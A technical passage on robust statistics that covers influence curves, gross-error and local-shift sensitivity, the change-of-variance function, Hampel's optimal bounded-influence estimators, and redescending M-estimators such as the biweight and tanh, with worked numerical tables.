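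Squaring and averaging the other curves recovers the variances already given for the median and for location M-estimators.

The influence curve can be zero everywhere. For example, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the squared distance between the sample's distribution and a hypothesised one. When the hypothesis is true, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the first derivative is zero. The statistic's behaviour then depends on the second-order term of the expansion, so the statistic shrinks like 1/n and its limiting distribution is not normal.

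### The Cramér–Rao bound

The expansion also yields the smallest variance an estimator can have. Let s(x) be the score, the derivative of the log density with respect to θ, and let I = E[s(X)²] be the Fisher information. If the true parameter rises by a small amount h, a Fisher-consistent T has to rise by h too. The linear approximation puts the rise at the average of IC over the new distribution. The density has changed by about h·s·f, so this average is h·E[IC·s]. Setting it equal to h gives

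E[IC(X)·s(X)] = 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of an average product to the product of the average squares. Here that means 1 ≤ V·I, or

V ≥ 1/I.

Equality holds only when IC is proportional to the score s, as it is for maximum likelihood, whose influence curve is s/I. For normal data with variance 1, the score is x − θ, so the optimal influence curve is that of the mean, a straight line that is unbounded. An estimator with a bounded influence curve therefore loses some efficiency on normal data.

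By the same algebra, the efficiency 1/(V·I) equals the squared correlation between the influence curve and the score. For the median of normal data, this correlation is the one between the sign of X and X itself, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the efficiency is 2/π ≈ 0.637.

### When the expansion fails

All of this depends on the remainder being small, which the definition of the influence curve doesn't guarantee. The definition fixes a point x and moves in a straight line from F towards δₓ. A derivative along straight lines is a Gateaux derivative, and the influence curve requires even less, because it uses only lines towards point masses. The empirical distribution Fₙ, however, approaches F from a direction, √n(Fₙ − F), that changes with n.

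To make a point about Fisher consistency, Nagy defines a functional that returns the average if the distribution is that of a finite sample and 0 otherwise. If F is standard normal, no mixture of F with another distribution is that of a finite sample, so the functional returns 0 for every such mixture and its influence curve at F is zero everywhere. The predicted large-sample variance is therefore 0, but on actual data the estimate is the sample mean, whose large-sample variance is 1.

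That functional is contrived, but the shorth, the mean of the shortest half of the sample, is a real estimator with the same defect. For standard normal data the shortest half runs from −0.674 to 0.674. Adding a small mass t at a point x inside this interval leaves the interval centred at zero and adds 2tx to the mean of the half. Adding it outside leaves the mean at zero. So the influence curve is 2x inside, 0 outside, and finite at the two edges. Its average square is 0.285, which cannot be the asymptotic variance because it is below the Cramér–Rao minimum of 1. The error shrinks only at the n^(−1/3) rate found in the Princeton study, so √n times the error grows without limit.

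The error comes from the position of the interval, which depends on the density's heights at the interval's two edges. A point mass elsewhere leaves those heights equal, but random variation in a real sample does not. Contamination with a smooth density that is higher at one edge than the other also moves the interval, and the influence curve does not capture this shift. The shorth therefore has an influence curve but no proper Gateaux derivative.

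Stronger derivatives rule out such cases. A Hadamard derivative requires the linear approximation to hold even when the direction changes along the way, provided the directions converge. *Functional Delta Method* proves that this is enough to obtain the limiting distribution of T(Fₙ), and gives a chain rule for building complicated functionals from simple ones. A Fréchet derivative requires the approximation error to be small uniformly over all distributions near F, which many good estimators don't satisfy. According to Nagy, quantiles have no Fréchet derivative, and neither does the mean, even though its expansion is exact.

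Boos and Serfling (1980), in *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions*, measured the distance between two distribution functions by the largest vertical gap between them. The gap between Fₙ and F, multiplied by √n, stays bounded in probability, so if the remainder is small compared with the gap, it is also small compared with 1/√n, and the normal limit follows. They proved this for a class of M-estimators that includes Huber's, and their conditions for the normal limit do not require a bounded ψ.

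Another solution is to start from the expansion. Kohl's *Asymptotic Theory of Robustness* summarises a 1994 book by Rieder that defines an influence curve as any function with average zero, finite average square and E[IC·s] = 1. An estimator has that curve if the expansion holds for that function with a negligible remainder. Under this definition, Nagy's example has the curve x, as it should, and the shorth has no influence curve.

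### Bounded influence and continuity

Hampel's idea of robustness as continuity has a precise form. An estimator is qualitatively robust at F if a small enough change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, with the same tolerance for all large n. "Small" here needs a suitable distance. In the Lévy distance, two distributions F and G are within ε of each other if

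F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε for every x.

Changing a fraction ε of the data by any amount keeps the distribution within ε of the original, and so does rounding every value by at most ε.

Hampel proved that if the estimates for all sample sizes come from one functional T, continuity of T at F in this distance is enough. Suppose the data come from some G close to F. In a large sample Fₙ is close to G, at a rate that doesn't depend on G, so it is also close to F. By continuity, T(Fₙ) is close to T(F). The same holds for data from F itself, so the distributions of the estimate under F and G both concentrate near T(F).

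Neither continuity nor a bounded influence curve implies the other. For example, take the median of data with density |x| between −1 and 1, which is zero at the centre. A mass t far to the right moves the median to √(t/(1 − t)). This goes to zero with t, and the median is continuous at this distribution. But 1% contamination moves it by 0.10 and 0.01% moves it by 0.01, so the ratio of shift to mass rises from 10 to 100. The ratio grows without limit as t shrinks, so the influence is infinite. With normal data, the normal-scores estimator, which uses the ranks of the observations, is also continuous but has the same unbounded straight-line influence curve as the mean.

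An exercise in the UBC notes gives an example of the opposite kind. It starts from the median and takes one step of Newton's method (the standard way to solve an equation by successive straight-line approximations) towards the Huber estimate, using the ordinary standard deviation as the scale. By the symmetry argument above, the error in the scale has no first-order effect, and the influence curve for k = 1.5 still levels off at 1.73. With 1,000 good observations centred at zero, one outlier should therefore shift the estimate by at most about 0.0017.

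If the outlier is at 5, the shift is indeed 0.0017. At 1,000 it is 0.047, and at a million it is 47. The outlier inflates the standard deviation, which widens the range in which observations get full weight, so the outlier raises the limit on its own influence. The influence curve does not show this because it holds x fixed while t goes to zero, and for any fixed x the standard deviation returns to its value without the outlier. If x moves out quickly enough as t shrinks, the mixture still converges to the normal distribution while the estimate goes to infinity. With the median absolute deviation as the scale, a single outlier can barely widen the range, and the shift stays near 0.0017 wherever the outlier lies.

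## What do the three summary numbers of the influence curve tell us?

Whole influence curves are awkward to compare, so Hampel's 1974 paper reduced the curve to three numbers. Each measures an estimator's response to a different kind of bad data.

Gross errors, such as a 46 typed for a 4.6, can land anywhere. The gross-error sensitivity allows for this by taking the worst place:

γ* = the largest value of |IC(x)| over all x.

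An estimator with a finite γ* is called B-robust (B for bias). A small fraction ε of bad data can shift its estimate by at most about ε·γ*, as Loh shows.

Rounding moves many observations a little. Moving one observation from x to y is the same as removing it at x and adding it at y, which changes the estimate by about [IC(y) − IC(x)]/n. Dividing by the distance moved gives the local-shift sensitivity, the steepest slope of the curve:

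λ* = the largest value of |IC(y) − IC(x)| / |y − x| over all pairs of different points.

Some values are so far out that they almost certainly don't belong with the rest, and an analyst may want them to have no effect on the estimate. The rejection point ρ* is the smallest distance from the centre beyond which the influence curve is zero. If there is no such distance, ρ* is infinite.

The table gives all three numbers for normal data with standard deviation 1. The Huber curve rises with slope 1/(2Φ(k) − 1) and levels off at k/(2Φ(k) − 1).

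| Estimator | γ* | λ* | ρ* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ∞ | 1 | ∞ | 1 |
| Huber, k = 2 | 2.10 | 1.05 | ∞ | 0.99 |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.15 | ∞ | 0.96 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | ∞ | 0.90 |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | ∞ | 0.79 |
| Median | 1.25 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.64 |

Going from the mean to k = 2 lowers γ* from infinity to 2.10 and reduces efficiency by 1 percentage point. Going from k = 0.5 to the median lowers γ* by only 0.05 and reduces efficiency by 15 percentage points.

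The estimate ε·γ* is accurate only for small ε. *Robust Statistics: The Approach Based on Influence Functions* (Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues, 1986) gives the rule of thumb that this kind of extrapolation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The Huber estimator's breakdown point is one half when the scale is known, so these limits are 12.5% and 25% bad data. With k = 1.5 and 12.5% bad data, ε·γ* is 0.22 and the true worst shift is 0.25. With 25% bad data, ε·γ* is 0.43 and the true worst shift is 0.59, so the rule is too optimistic there.

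### Why no estimator has a lower γ* than the median

If every observation rises by a small amount, a location estimate has to rise by the same amount, so the average slope of its influence curve must be 1:

∫ IC′(x) f(x) dx = 1.

It follows at once that λ* can't be below 1, and the mean, whose slope is 1 everywhere, attains this minimum.

Now suppose the density f is symmetric with a single peak at 0. Since f(x) is never more than f(0), the total rise of the curve from left to right, ∫ IC′(x) dx, must be at least 1/f(0). But a curve that stays between −γ* and γ* can rise by at most 2γ* if it never falls. Therefore

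γ* ≥ 1/(2f(0)),

which is 1.253 for normal data. (Integration by parts gives the same bound for curves that do fall.) To reach the bound, a curve must do all its rising at the peak of the density, in one jump. That is the median's curve.

The same argument explains why λ* tends to be higher in the table when γ* is lower. An influence curve with a low maximum has to rise within a narrow range where data are dense, so it must be steep there.

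Estimators of spread have a similar bound. The lowest possible γ* for estimating the standard deviation of normal data is 1.17. The median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.483, reaches this minimum, but its efficiency is only 37%.

### A finite γ* can still be enormous

The influence curve of an M-estimator is ψ divided by an average slope. If that slope is small, the influence curve can be large even when ψ is bounded. For example, if half the data are centred at −3 and half at +3, each with standard deviation 1, the density at the median is 0.0044 and the median's γ* is 113.

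Cojocea (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments*, gives a less obvious case. An increasing function G maps each observation to a number between 0 and 1. The statistician averages these numbers and maps the average p back to the original scale, which gives b = G⁻¹(p). No observation, however wild, can add more than 1/n to the average, so the method looks safe. Its gross-error sensitivity is

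γ* = max(p, 1 − p) / G′(b).

Where G is nearly flat, a tiny change in the average becomes a large change in b.

When G = Φ and the data are normal with centre μ and standard deviation 1, the method returns μ/√2, as Cojocea shows, so multiplying by √2 makes it Fisher consistent. At μ = 0 the corrected estimator has γ* = 1.77 and an efficiency of 95%, almost the same as Huber's estimator with k = 1.5. Its γ* rises to 8.9 at μ = 2 and 193 at μ = 4. If 1% of the data lies far below the rest when μ = 4, the corrected estimate falls from 4 to 3.18, whereas the Huber estimate falls by 0.017.

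The trouble comes from fixing G before seeing where the data are. Cojocea instead centres and scales G with the sample median and median absolute deviation. In simulations with 100 observations, a tenth of them from a normal distribution ten times as wide, n times the estimator's variance was 1.53 for a version of this method, compared with 1.45 for a Huber estimator, 1.86 for the median and 10.76 for the mean.

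### Does the median's infinite λ* matter?

Usually it matters very little. If no observation moves by more than h, the median can't either. The sleep data come in tenths of an hour, so rounding changed each value, and therefore the median, by at most three minutes.

Very coarse rounding does affect the estimators differently. Suppose we round normal data with centre 0.3 and standard deviation 1 to whole numbers. In a large sample, the mean of the rounded values is still 0.300, because the rounding errors cancel almost perfectly. The Huber estimate with k = 1.5 is 0.293. The median is 0, and collecting more data won't improve it, but its error of 0.3 is still smaller than the largest rounding error, 0.5.

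The rule "run Grubbs' test, then average the remaining observations" also has a jump in its influence. Its λ* is infinite, like the median's, so λ* doesn't distinguish the two. But the jump does harm in this rule, because the estimate can move further than the data did, which never happens with the median.

Because λ* records only the steepest slope of the influence curve, an average over the data may be more informative. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger–Kantorovich geometry* (Jaffe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity as the expected sum of the squared derivatives of the estimate with respect to each observation. In large samples, n times this sensitivity is the average squared slope of the influence curve.

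For a Huber estimator the two measures coincide. If a share B of the data lies within k of the centre, the slope is 1/B there and zero elsewhere, so the average squared slope is B·(1/B²) = 1/B, which equals λ*. The mean has the lowest possible value, 1, and the median's is unbounded. This is because the median of, say, 101 observations is a single observation, with all of its measurement noise, while the mean averages the noise down to about a tenth. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is negligible beside the median's standard error of about 0.125.

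On normal data the mean has both the lowest variance and the lowest sensitivity, so there is no trade-off between them. There is one when the errors follow the Laplace distribution, with density ½e^(−|x|), for which the median is the maximum likelihood estimate. The median has variance 1 and unbounded sensitivity, while the mean has variance 2 and sensitivity 1. Jaffe and colleagues derive the best compromises. One of them uses ψ(u) = sign(u)·(1 − e^(−|u|)), where u is the distance from the estimate, and its variance and sensitivity are both 4/3. Its λ* is 2, because the curve is steepest at the centre and flattens gradually. Huber estimators come close to these optimal curves, with a worst-case relative efficiency of about 0.954.

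This sensitivity is no substitute for γ*. It concerns small disturbances only, and by that measure the mean is the best estimator there is.

### The median doesn't reject outliers

Every estimator in the table has an infinite rejection point. Even the median responds to outliers, although people often describe it as ignoring them. In a sample of 1,000 standard normal observations, adding one more on the high side raises the median by about 0.00125, however far out the new observation lies.

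Deleting extreme values doesn't guarantee a finite ρ*. The 20% trimmed mean of the sleep data, which leaves out the 4.6, is 1.33 hours. If the tenth patient had gained 0.0 hours instead of 4.6, the rule would have dropped that value too, but the result would have been 1.17, because the mean would then include the 0.8 and leave out the 1.8. The estimate therefore still depends on which side the outlier is on. An M-estimator has a finite ρ* only if its ψ is redescending, meaning that it returns to zero for distant observations.

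### How contamination changes the variance

Besides moving an estimate, bad data change its variance, and with it the length of an honest confidence interval. Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues treat this with a second derivative-like curve, the change-of-variance function. Place a small fraction t of the data at x and −x in equal parts, so that the centre stays put, and differentiate the large-sample variance V with respect to t at t = 0. For a location M-estimator, write A for the average of ψ² and B for the average slope of ψ. Then V = A/B², and the derivative is

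CVF(x) = V·[1 + ψ(x)²/A − 2ψ′(x)/B].

Bad data at x increase the variance through the ψ(x)² term. They also change the average slope of ψ, which lowers the variance if ψ is rising at x and raises it if ψ is falling. For the mean of standard normal data the formula gives x² − 1, so bad data within one standard deviation of the centre reduce the variance, while bad data further out increase it by an amount that grows without limit as x moves away.

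The largest value of CVF(x)/V, written κ*, is the counterpart of γ*. If ψ never falls, κ* equals 1 + γ*²/V. It can't be less than 2, its value for the median, because the largest squared influence, γ*², is at least as large as the average squared influence, V. For the Huber estimator with k = 1.5, κ* is 3.9, so 1% of bad data raises the variance by at most about 3.9%. That agrees with the rise from 1.037 to 1.078 in the worst-case variances of Huber's game.

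An estimator can have a modest γ* and an infinite κ*. One example has ψ(x) = x for |x| ≤ 3 and zero beyond, which in effect averages the observations within three standard deviations of the estimate. On normal data its γ* is 3.1 and its variance is 1.03. If 1% of the data is bad and spread evenly over the ranges 2.9 to 3.1 and −3.1 to −2.9, the variance rises to 1.51, because a slight change in the estimate moves many observations across the cut-off. Narrower ranges raise the variance further.

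### Several parameters at once

With several parameters, IC(x) is a vector that gives an observation's influence on each one. The obvious way to define γ* is as the greatest length of this vector, but that length depends on the parameters' units.

Suppose an analyst summarises the sleep data by the median and estimates the variance by the square of the scaled median absolute deviation, which is 0.593 hours. Under a normal model with that spread, an observation has an influence of 0.74 hours on the centre and 0.82 squared hours on the variance, so γ* is 1.11. In minutes, the two influences are 45 and 2,953, and γ* is 2,953. An estimator with twice the influence on the centre and the same influence on the variance would have a γ* 53% higher in hours but only 0.03% higher in minutes. A bound on γ* in minutes would therefore hardly restrict the influence on the centre.

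Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues give two versions that don't depend on units. Let V now be the matrix of large-sample variances and covariances, which is the average of IC(x)·IC(x)ᵀ, and let J be the Fisher information matrix. The self-standardised sensitivity is

γ*ₛ = the largest value of √(IC(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ IC(x)),

and the information-standardised sensitivity is

γ*ᵢ = the largest value of √(IC(x)ᵀ J IC(x)).

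A change of units multiplies IC(x) by a matrix, and the change in V⁻¹ or J cancels it.

The self-standardised version, γ*ₛ, measures influence in units of the estimator's own standard error. To first order, one bad observation can move the estimate of any linear combination of the parameters by at most γ*ₛ/√n standard errors. But an inefficient estimator can have a small γ*ₛ just because its V is large. The information-standardised version, γ*ᵢ, uses the smallest attainable standard errors instead, so it is never below γ*ₛ. For the median together with the scaled median absolute deviation on normal data, γ*ₛ is 1.41 and γ*ᵢ is 2.07.

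The 1.41 is √2, the smallest value any pair of estimators can have. With p parameters, the average of IC(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ IC(x) over the data is p, so its largest value is at least p and γ*ₛ is at least √p. In a model with 25 parameters and 100 observations, a single observation at some point can always move some combination of the estimates by about half a standard error.

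## Which estimator is most efficient when influence is bounded?

In many models the score is unbounded, so keeping γ* below a limit c reduces efficiency. Hampel found the estimator that loses the least efficiency under this limit. The result is Lemma 5 of his 1968 thesis, and he published it in his 1974 paper on the influence curve.

The recipe starts from the score s(x). Subtract a constant a, then cut the result off at −b and b:

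ψ(x) = max(−b, min(b, s(x) − a)).

The constant a is chosen so that ψ averages to zero under the model. Such an a always exists, because raising a from very low to very high values lowers the average of ψ continuously from b to −b. If d is the average of ψ(X)·s(X), the M-estimator with this ψ has influence curve ψ/d, so its γ* is b/d. By Hampel's theorem, no other Fisher-consistent estimator with γ* ≤ b/d has as small a large-sample variance.

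### The proof

Let c = b/d, and let IC be the influence curve of any competitor. Fisher consistency gives E[IC] = 0 and E[IC·s] = 1, and the bound gives |IC(x)| ≤ c for every x. Now measure how far IC lies from the rescaled score (s − a)/d:

E[(IC − (s − a)/d)²] = E[IC²] − 2/d + E[(s − a)²]/d².

The middle term is −2/d for every competitor because E[IC·(s − a)] = 1, and the last term doesn't involve IC. So the competitor with the smallest variance E[IC²] is the one closest to (s − a)/d.

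That problem can be solved one point at a time. At each x, the number between −c and c closest to (s(x) − a)/d is (s(x) − a)/d cut off at ±c, which is ψ(x)/d. This step leaves out the two conditions on the averages, but ψ/d meets both because a and d were chosen so that it would. Any other allowed curve is further from the target and so has a larger variance.

### Three models

For the mean of normal data with variance 1, the score x − θ is symmetric, so a = 0 and the theorem gives Huber's ψ with k = b. The Huber estimators are therefore the most efficient at every level of γ* down to 1.25, the median's value.

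For the standard deviation of normal data with a known centre, the score at σ = 1 is x² − 1. It can grow without limit but can't fall below −1, so a loose bound cuts off only the top. One of the optimal estimators counts any observation more than two standard deviations out as if it were exactly two out. It solves

average of min(x²/σ̂², 4) = 0.921,

with γ* = 2.08 and an efficiency of 89%. The 0.921 comes from the recentring constant. The average of x²/σ² is 1 for normal data, but capping the large values at 4 lowers it to 0.921. An analyst who left a 1 on the right-hand side would underestimate σ by about 5%, however large the sample.

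A tighter bound lowers the cap. When γ* reaches 1.24, the cap is at 1.04 standard deviations, the efficiency is 51%, and the lower cut-off also takes effect, so that all very small observations count the same. As the bound tightens further, the two cut-offs converge to 0.674 standard deviations. In the limit, ψ depends only on whether an observation lies more or less than 0.674σ̂ from the centre, and the solution is the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.483.

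Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, with density e^(−x/θ)/θ and mean θ. At θ = 1 the score is x − 1, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean. If the cap is at v times the estimated mean, the optimal estimator solves

average of min(x/θ̂, v) = 1 − e^(−v).

For v = 3 the right-hand side is 0.950, and an analyst who used 1 instead would get an estimate 6% too low.

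| Cap v | γ* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None (sample mean) | ∞ | 1 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 0.97 |
| 3.5 | 2.93 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.80 |
| Limit (median divided by 0.693) | 1.44 | 0.48 |

Bounding influence reduces efficiency more for the exponential mean than for the normal mean, although the sample mean has variance 1 in both models. At 95% efficiency, γ* is 2.93 for the exponential and 1.64 for the normal. About 5% of uncontaminated exponential observations exceed three times the mean, and they carry much of the information about θ.

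The theorem concerns influence curves, so it isn't limited to M-estimators. Rousseeuw, in *Estimation and Testing by Means of Optimally Robust Statistics*, extends it to estimators built from ordered data or ranks, and to the matching tests. For the normal mean, the optimal estimator based on ordered data is the trimmed mean that drops a share Φ(−b) of the observations from each end. Dropping 6.7% from each end gives the same influence curve on normal data as a Huber estimator with k = 1.5.

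### Several parameters

With several parameters, the score is a vector and a matrix A replaces the constant 1/d. The optimal influence curve is A(s(x) − a), shortened to length b wherever it is longer. The vector a and the matrix A are chosen to make the estimator Fisher consistent. Completing the square, as before, shows that this curve minimises the *sum* of the parameters' variances among all curves whose length never exceeds b.

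The simplest case is estimating the centre of p independent normal measurements, each with variance 1. By symmetry a is zero and A is a multiple of the identity, so each observation pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance, up to a maximum strength. In the limit of the tightest bound, every observation pulls with the same strength, and the estimate is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Its efficiency is 64% for p = 1, 79% for p = 2 and 95% for p = 10. But its γ* also rises, from 1.25 to 1.60 to 3.24, so the loss of efficiency is small in ten dimensions partly because the bound is so loose.

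With several parameters, the claim of optimality is weaker than with one. The bound limits the total length of the influence vector, so the more an observation influences one parameter, the less it can influence another. Minimising the variance for different parameters leads to different estimators, and in general no estimator is best for every combination of parameters. Werner Stahel corrected an early, false claim of optimality for several parameters.

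The answer also depends on how we measure the length of the influence. If Fisher information sets the units, the theorem applies unchanged after a rescaling of the parameters. The self-standardised version is harder because its units come from the covariance matrix V, which differs between estimators. Take the estimator that is optimal when the units are held fixed at its own V. Suppose a rival meets the same self-standardised bound, and its covariance matrix V′ gives no combination of parameters a larger variance than V does. The rival's influence is then no longer in units of V than in units of V′, so it also meets the bound in the fixed units. But the original estimator has the smallest total variance in those units, so V′ must equal V. No rival that meets the bound can therefore match the original's variance for every combination of parameters and improve on it for some, though a rival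 may have a smaller variance for particular combinations.

### Huber's route and Hampel's

The minimax game and Hampel's theorem give the same family of estimators for the normal mean. Huber fixes the fraction ε of bad data and derives k from it, while Hampel fixes the largest allowed influence.

Outside this case, Hampel's approach applies more widely. Loh gives the explicit minimax solution for symmetric densities whose logarithm is concave. Hampel's theorem requires little more than a score with finite Fisher information, so it also covers skewed models like the exponential and densities with heavy tails. For example, the score of the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is 4x/(3 + x²), which never exceeds 1.155 in size. Maximum likelihood already has γ* = 1.73 there, so any looser bound doesn't reduce efficiency.

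A derivative at ε = 0 describes an infinitely small amount of contamination, but real data may have 5% or 10%. Huber's worst-case variances are exact at any ε, so they are a good test of how well the derivative predicts the effect of larger amounts. The largest relative rate at which bad data raise the variance V is κ*. If the variance keeps growing at that rate, it reaches V·e^(εκ*) at contamination ε. The table compares this prediction with the exact worst case.

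| Estimator | 5% bad, predicted | 5% bad, exact | 10% bad, predicted | 10% bad, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.736 | 1.741 | 1.919 | 1.939 |
| k = 1 | 1.282 | 1.284 | 1.485 | 1.495 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.260 | 1.258 | 1.530 | 1.522 |
| k = 2 | 1.320 | 1.307 | 1.724 | 1.665 |

The largest error is under 4%. Minimising the prediction over k gives k = 1.37 for 5% contamination and 1.10 for 10%, compared with Huber's exact values of 1.40 and 1.14. So the infinitesimal theory is accurate for Huber estimators of a normal mean at realistic levels of contamination.

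The influence curve does not accurately predict the effect of outliers for every estimator. The trimmed mean that drops 6.7% of the data from each end has the same influence curve as the Huber estimator with k = 1.5. But if 10% of the data lies far out on one side, a third of those bad values survive the trimming and can shift the trimmed mean by any amount.

A separate line of work lets the contamination shrink as the sample grows, with ε = r/√n for a fixed r. Kohl gives the reason for this rate. Departures of that size still affect statistical procedures, but no goodness-of-fit test is certain to detect them. With r = 0.5, the fraction of bad data is 5% for 100 observations and 0.5% for 10,000. The worst bias is about εγ*, which now shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so n times the worst mean squared error is approximately

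V + r²γ*².

This puts bias and variance into one criterion, and it allows one-sided contamination, which Huber's game excluded. For any given γ*, Hampel's theorem supplies the smallest V, so only the cut-off remains to be found. For the normal mean, differentiating with respect to k gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = nε².

Huber's equation for k has the same left-hand side, with ε/(1 − ε) on the right. The two equations agree when nε is close to 1, meaning the sample contains about one bad value. With 100 observations and 1% bad data, both give k = 1.95. With 5% bad data, Huber's k is 1.40 but the new equation gives 0.86, because five errors on the same side produce a bias that symmetric errors don't. The difference in performance is modest, with a criterion of 1.64 at k = 0.86 and 1.74 at k = 1.40, compared with 1.96 for the median.

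### Choosing the bound

The theorem doesn't specify c. One convention is to fix the loss of efficiency when the model holds, which Anscombe called the premium, and get as much protection as that loss allows. For the normal mean, a 5% loss gives k = 1.345 and γ* = 1.64. Another convention is to guess the fraction of bad data and use Huber's k for that fraction. The two give similar results, since k = 1.345 is Huber's choice for 5.8% contamination, within the 5 to 10% that Hampel considered usual.

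The exact choice of k matters little for the sleep data, as in Huber's game. The estimate is 1.34 hours with k = 1, 1.37 with k = 1.345 and 1.40 with k = 2, a range of under four minutes. The choice matters more in a skewed model, because each reduction in γ* loses more efficiency and the recentring constant relies on the model's tail being right.

### Stability without a model

In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) study a similar question without assuming a parametric model. They require that replacing any one observation in any data set moves the estimate by at most β, which they call worst-case stability, and look for the smallest mean squared error it allows. Replacing an observation removes one influence and adds another, so nβ plays roughly the role of 2γ*.

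However, requiring β to hold for every data set is much stricter than bounding γ*, which describes the estimator at only one distribution. The median of 101 values fails this requirement. If 50 values are 0 and 51 are 1,000, changing one of the 1,000s to 0 moves the median by 1,000. No useful estimator meets the requirement if the true mean could be anything. Replacing all n observations one by one turns any data set into any other and moves the estimate by at most nβ. If two possible means are much further apart than nβ, the estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

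Chakraborty and colleagues therefore bound the range of possible means. If every observation lies between −r and r, the sample mean has β = 2r/n without any adjustment. Requiring more stability than that greatly increases the error. With 100 observations, the smallest worst-case squared error is r²/121 when β is unconstrained. If β must be half the sample mean's, the best estimator is half the sample mean, and the error rises to r²/4.

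For data without limits, suppose only that the average of X² is at most r². An estimator that achieves the best possible rate replaces every observation larger than nβ/2 in size by zero and averages the result. Up to constant factors, its worst squared error is

r⁴/(nβ)² + r²/n,

as long as this is below r². The r²/n term is the usual sampling error. The other term is the squared bias from truncation, and if nβ is held fixed it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Hampel's estimators avoid such a bias at the model because the constant a corrects for it. Here there is no model from which to calculate a. To bring the truncation bias down to the level of the sampling error, nβ has to grow like r√n, which means letting single observations have more and more influence relative to an average one.

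Chakraborty and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, average-case stability, which limits how much the estimate changes on average when each observation is left out in turn. Under this requirement, a β of 24r/n is enough to recover the usual error rate for the same heavy-tailed data. Their estimator is the sample mean, shrunk only if the average size of the observations exceeds 2r. It gives little protection against a gross error. With r = 1 and 100 standard normal observations, replacing one of them by 100 moves the estimate by about 1, or ten standard errors, and usually doesn't trigger the shrinkage. The estimator still meets the requirement because the other 99 observations have very little influence, which keeps the average change low.

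## Should a distant outlier be ignored altogether?

A Huber estimator gives the patient at 4.6 hours the same influence as the one at 2.4, and would do so even if the value were 46. A gain of 46 hours of sleep in one night is impossible, so that value would certainly be a mistake, and any influence it had would do harm. Redescending M-estimators remove this influence because their ψ rises near the centre but returns to zero farther out.

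Maximum likelihood already gives distant observations little influence when the model has heavy enough tails. For the Cauchy distribution, ψ(u) = 2u/(1 + u²), which peaks at u = 1 and then falls towards zero without reaching it. The estimators in this section go further and give distant observations exactly zero weight.

### Four curves

Write u for the distance of an observation from the estimate, in units of the scale s. Hampel's three-part estimator, one of those in the Princeton study, is made of straight lines:

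ψ(u) = u for |u| ≤ a,
ψ(u) = a·sign(u) for a < |u| ≤ b,
ψ(u) = a·sign(u)·(r − |u|)/(r − b) for b < |u| ≤ r,

and zero beyond r. Each constant has its own job. The height a controls the gross-error sensitivity γ*, r is the rejection point, and the gap between b and r sets how steeply the curve comes down.

Andrews's sine and Tukey's biweight need only one constant each:

sine: ψ(u) = a·sin(u/a) for |u| ≤ πa, zero beyond;
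biweight: ψ(u) = u·(1 − u²/c²)² for |u| ≤ c, zero beyond.

The sine and the biweight both round off the three-part shape, though the sine still has a corner where it reaches zero. Neither came from solving an optimisation problem. Albert Beaton and Tukey introduced the biweight in 1974 for fitting polynomials to spectroscopic data.

One could instead look for the most efficient estimator with a given rejection point r. The proof of Hampel's theorem adapts easily. The best influence curve is still the allowed curve closest to the rescaled score, so on normal data ψ(u) = u up to r, then drops straight to zero. But this drop makes the change-of-variance sensitivity κ* infinite, as it did for the cut-off at three standard deviations.

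The hyperbolic tangent estimator was designed around this problem. It has the smallest large-sample variance on normal data among estimators whose rejection point is at most r and whose κ* is at most some limit K. A limit on κ* also keeps γ* finite, so no separate bound is needed. On the way down, the curve falls as fast as the limit allows, which means that the change-of-variance function stays at K:

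1 + ψ²/A − 2ψ′/B = K,

where A is the average of ψ² and B the average slope, both under the normal model. This is a differential equation for ψ, and its solution that reaches zero at r is

ψ(u) = √(A(K − 1)) · tanh[½·√((K − 1)B²/A)·(r − |u|)]·sign(u).

Nearer the centre, ψ(u) = u, as for the mean. A and B depend on ψ, so the constants have to be found by iteration. For r = 4 and K = 4.5, ψ(u) equals u when |u| ≤ 1.63 and 1.68·tanh(0.915·(4 − |u|))·sign(u) when 1.63 < |u| ≤ 4. Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues report an efficiency of 0.956 and a γ* of 1.86 for this estimator.

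### What redescending costs

The table compares the other three, tuned to 95% efficiency on normal data, with a Huber estimator of the same efficiency. The last column shows the large-sample variance under a Cauchy distribution, with the scaled median absolute deviation as s. The smallest possible variance in that column is 2, and the median's is 2.47.

| Estimator | Efficiency | γ* | κ* | ρ* | Cauchy variance |
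|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 0.950 | 1.64 | 3.55 | ∞ | 3.51 |
| Three-part, a = 1.35, b = 3.16, r = 7.21 | 0.950 | 1.64 | 4.37 | 7.21 | 2.93 |
| Sine, a = 1.339 | 0.950 | 1.77 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 2.79 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 0.950 | 1.77 | 4.56 | 4.69 | 2.79 |
| Tanh, r = 4, K = 4.5 | 0.956 | 1.86 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.01 |

The sine and the biweight are practically the same estimator. A Huber estimator with k = 1.41 matches the efficiency of the tanh estimator and has a γ* of 1.68 and a Cauchy variance of 3.62. By comparison, the tanh estimator's γ* is about 11% higher on normal data, but its variance under the Cauchy is 17% lower. The median has a lower variance than all five under the Cauchy, but its efficiency on normal data is only 64%.

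By Hampel's theorem, an estimator whose ψ returns to zero can at best match the γ* of Huber's estimator at the same efficiency. The three-part estimator nearly matches it, because its ψ starts to fall toward zero only where normal data are very rare.

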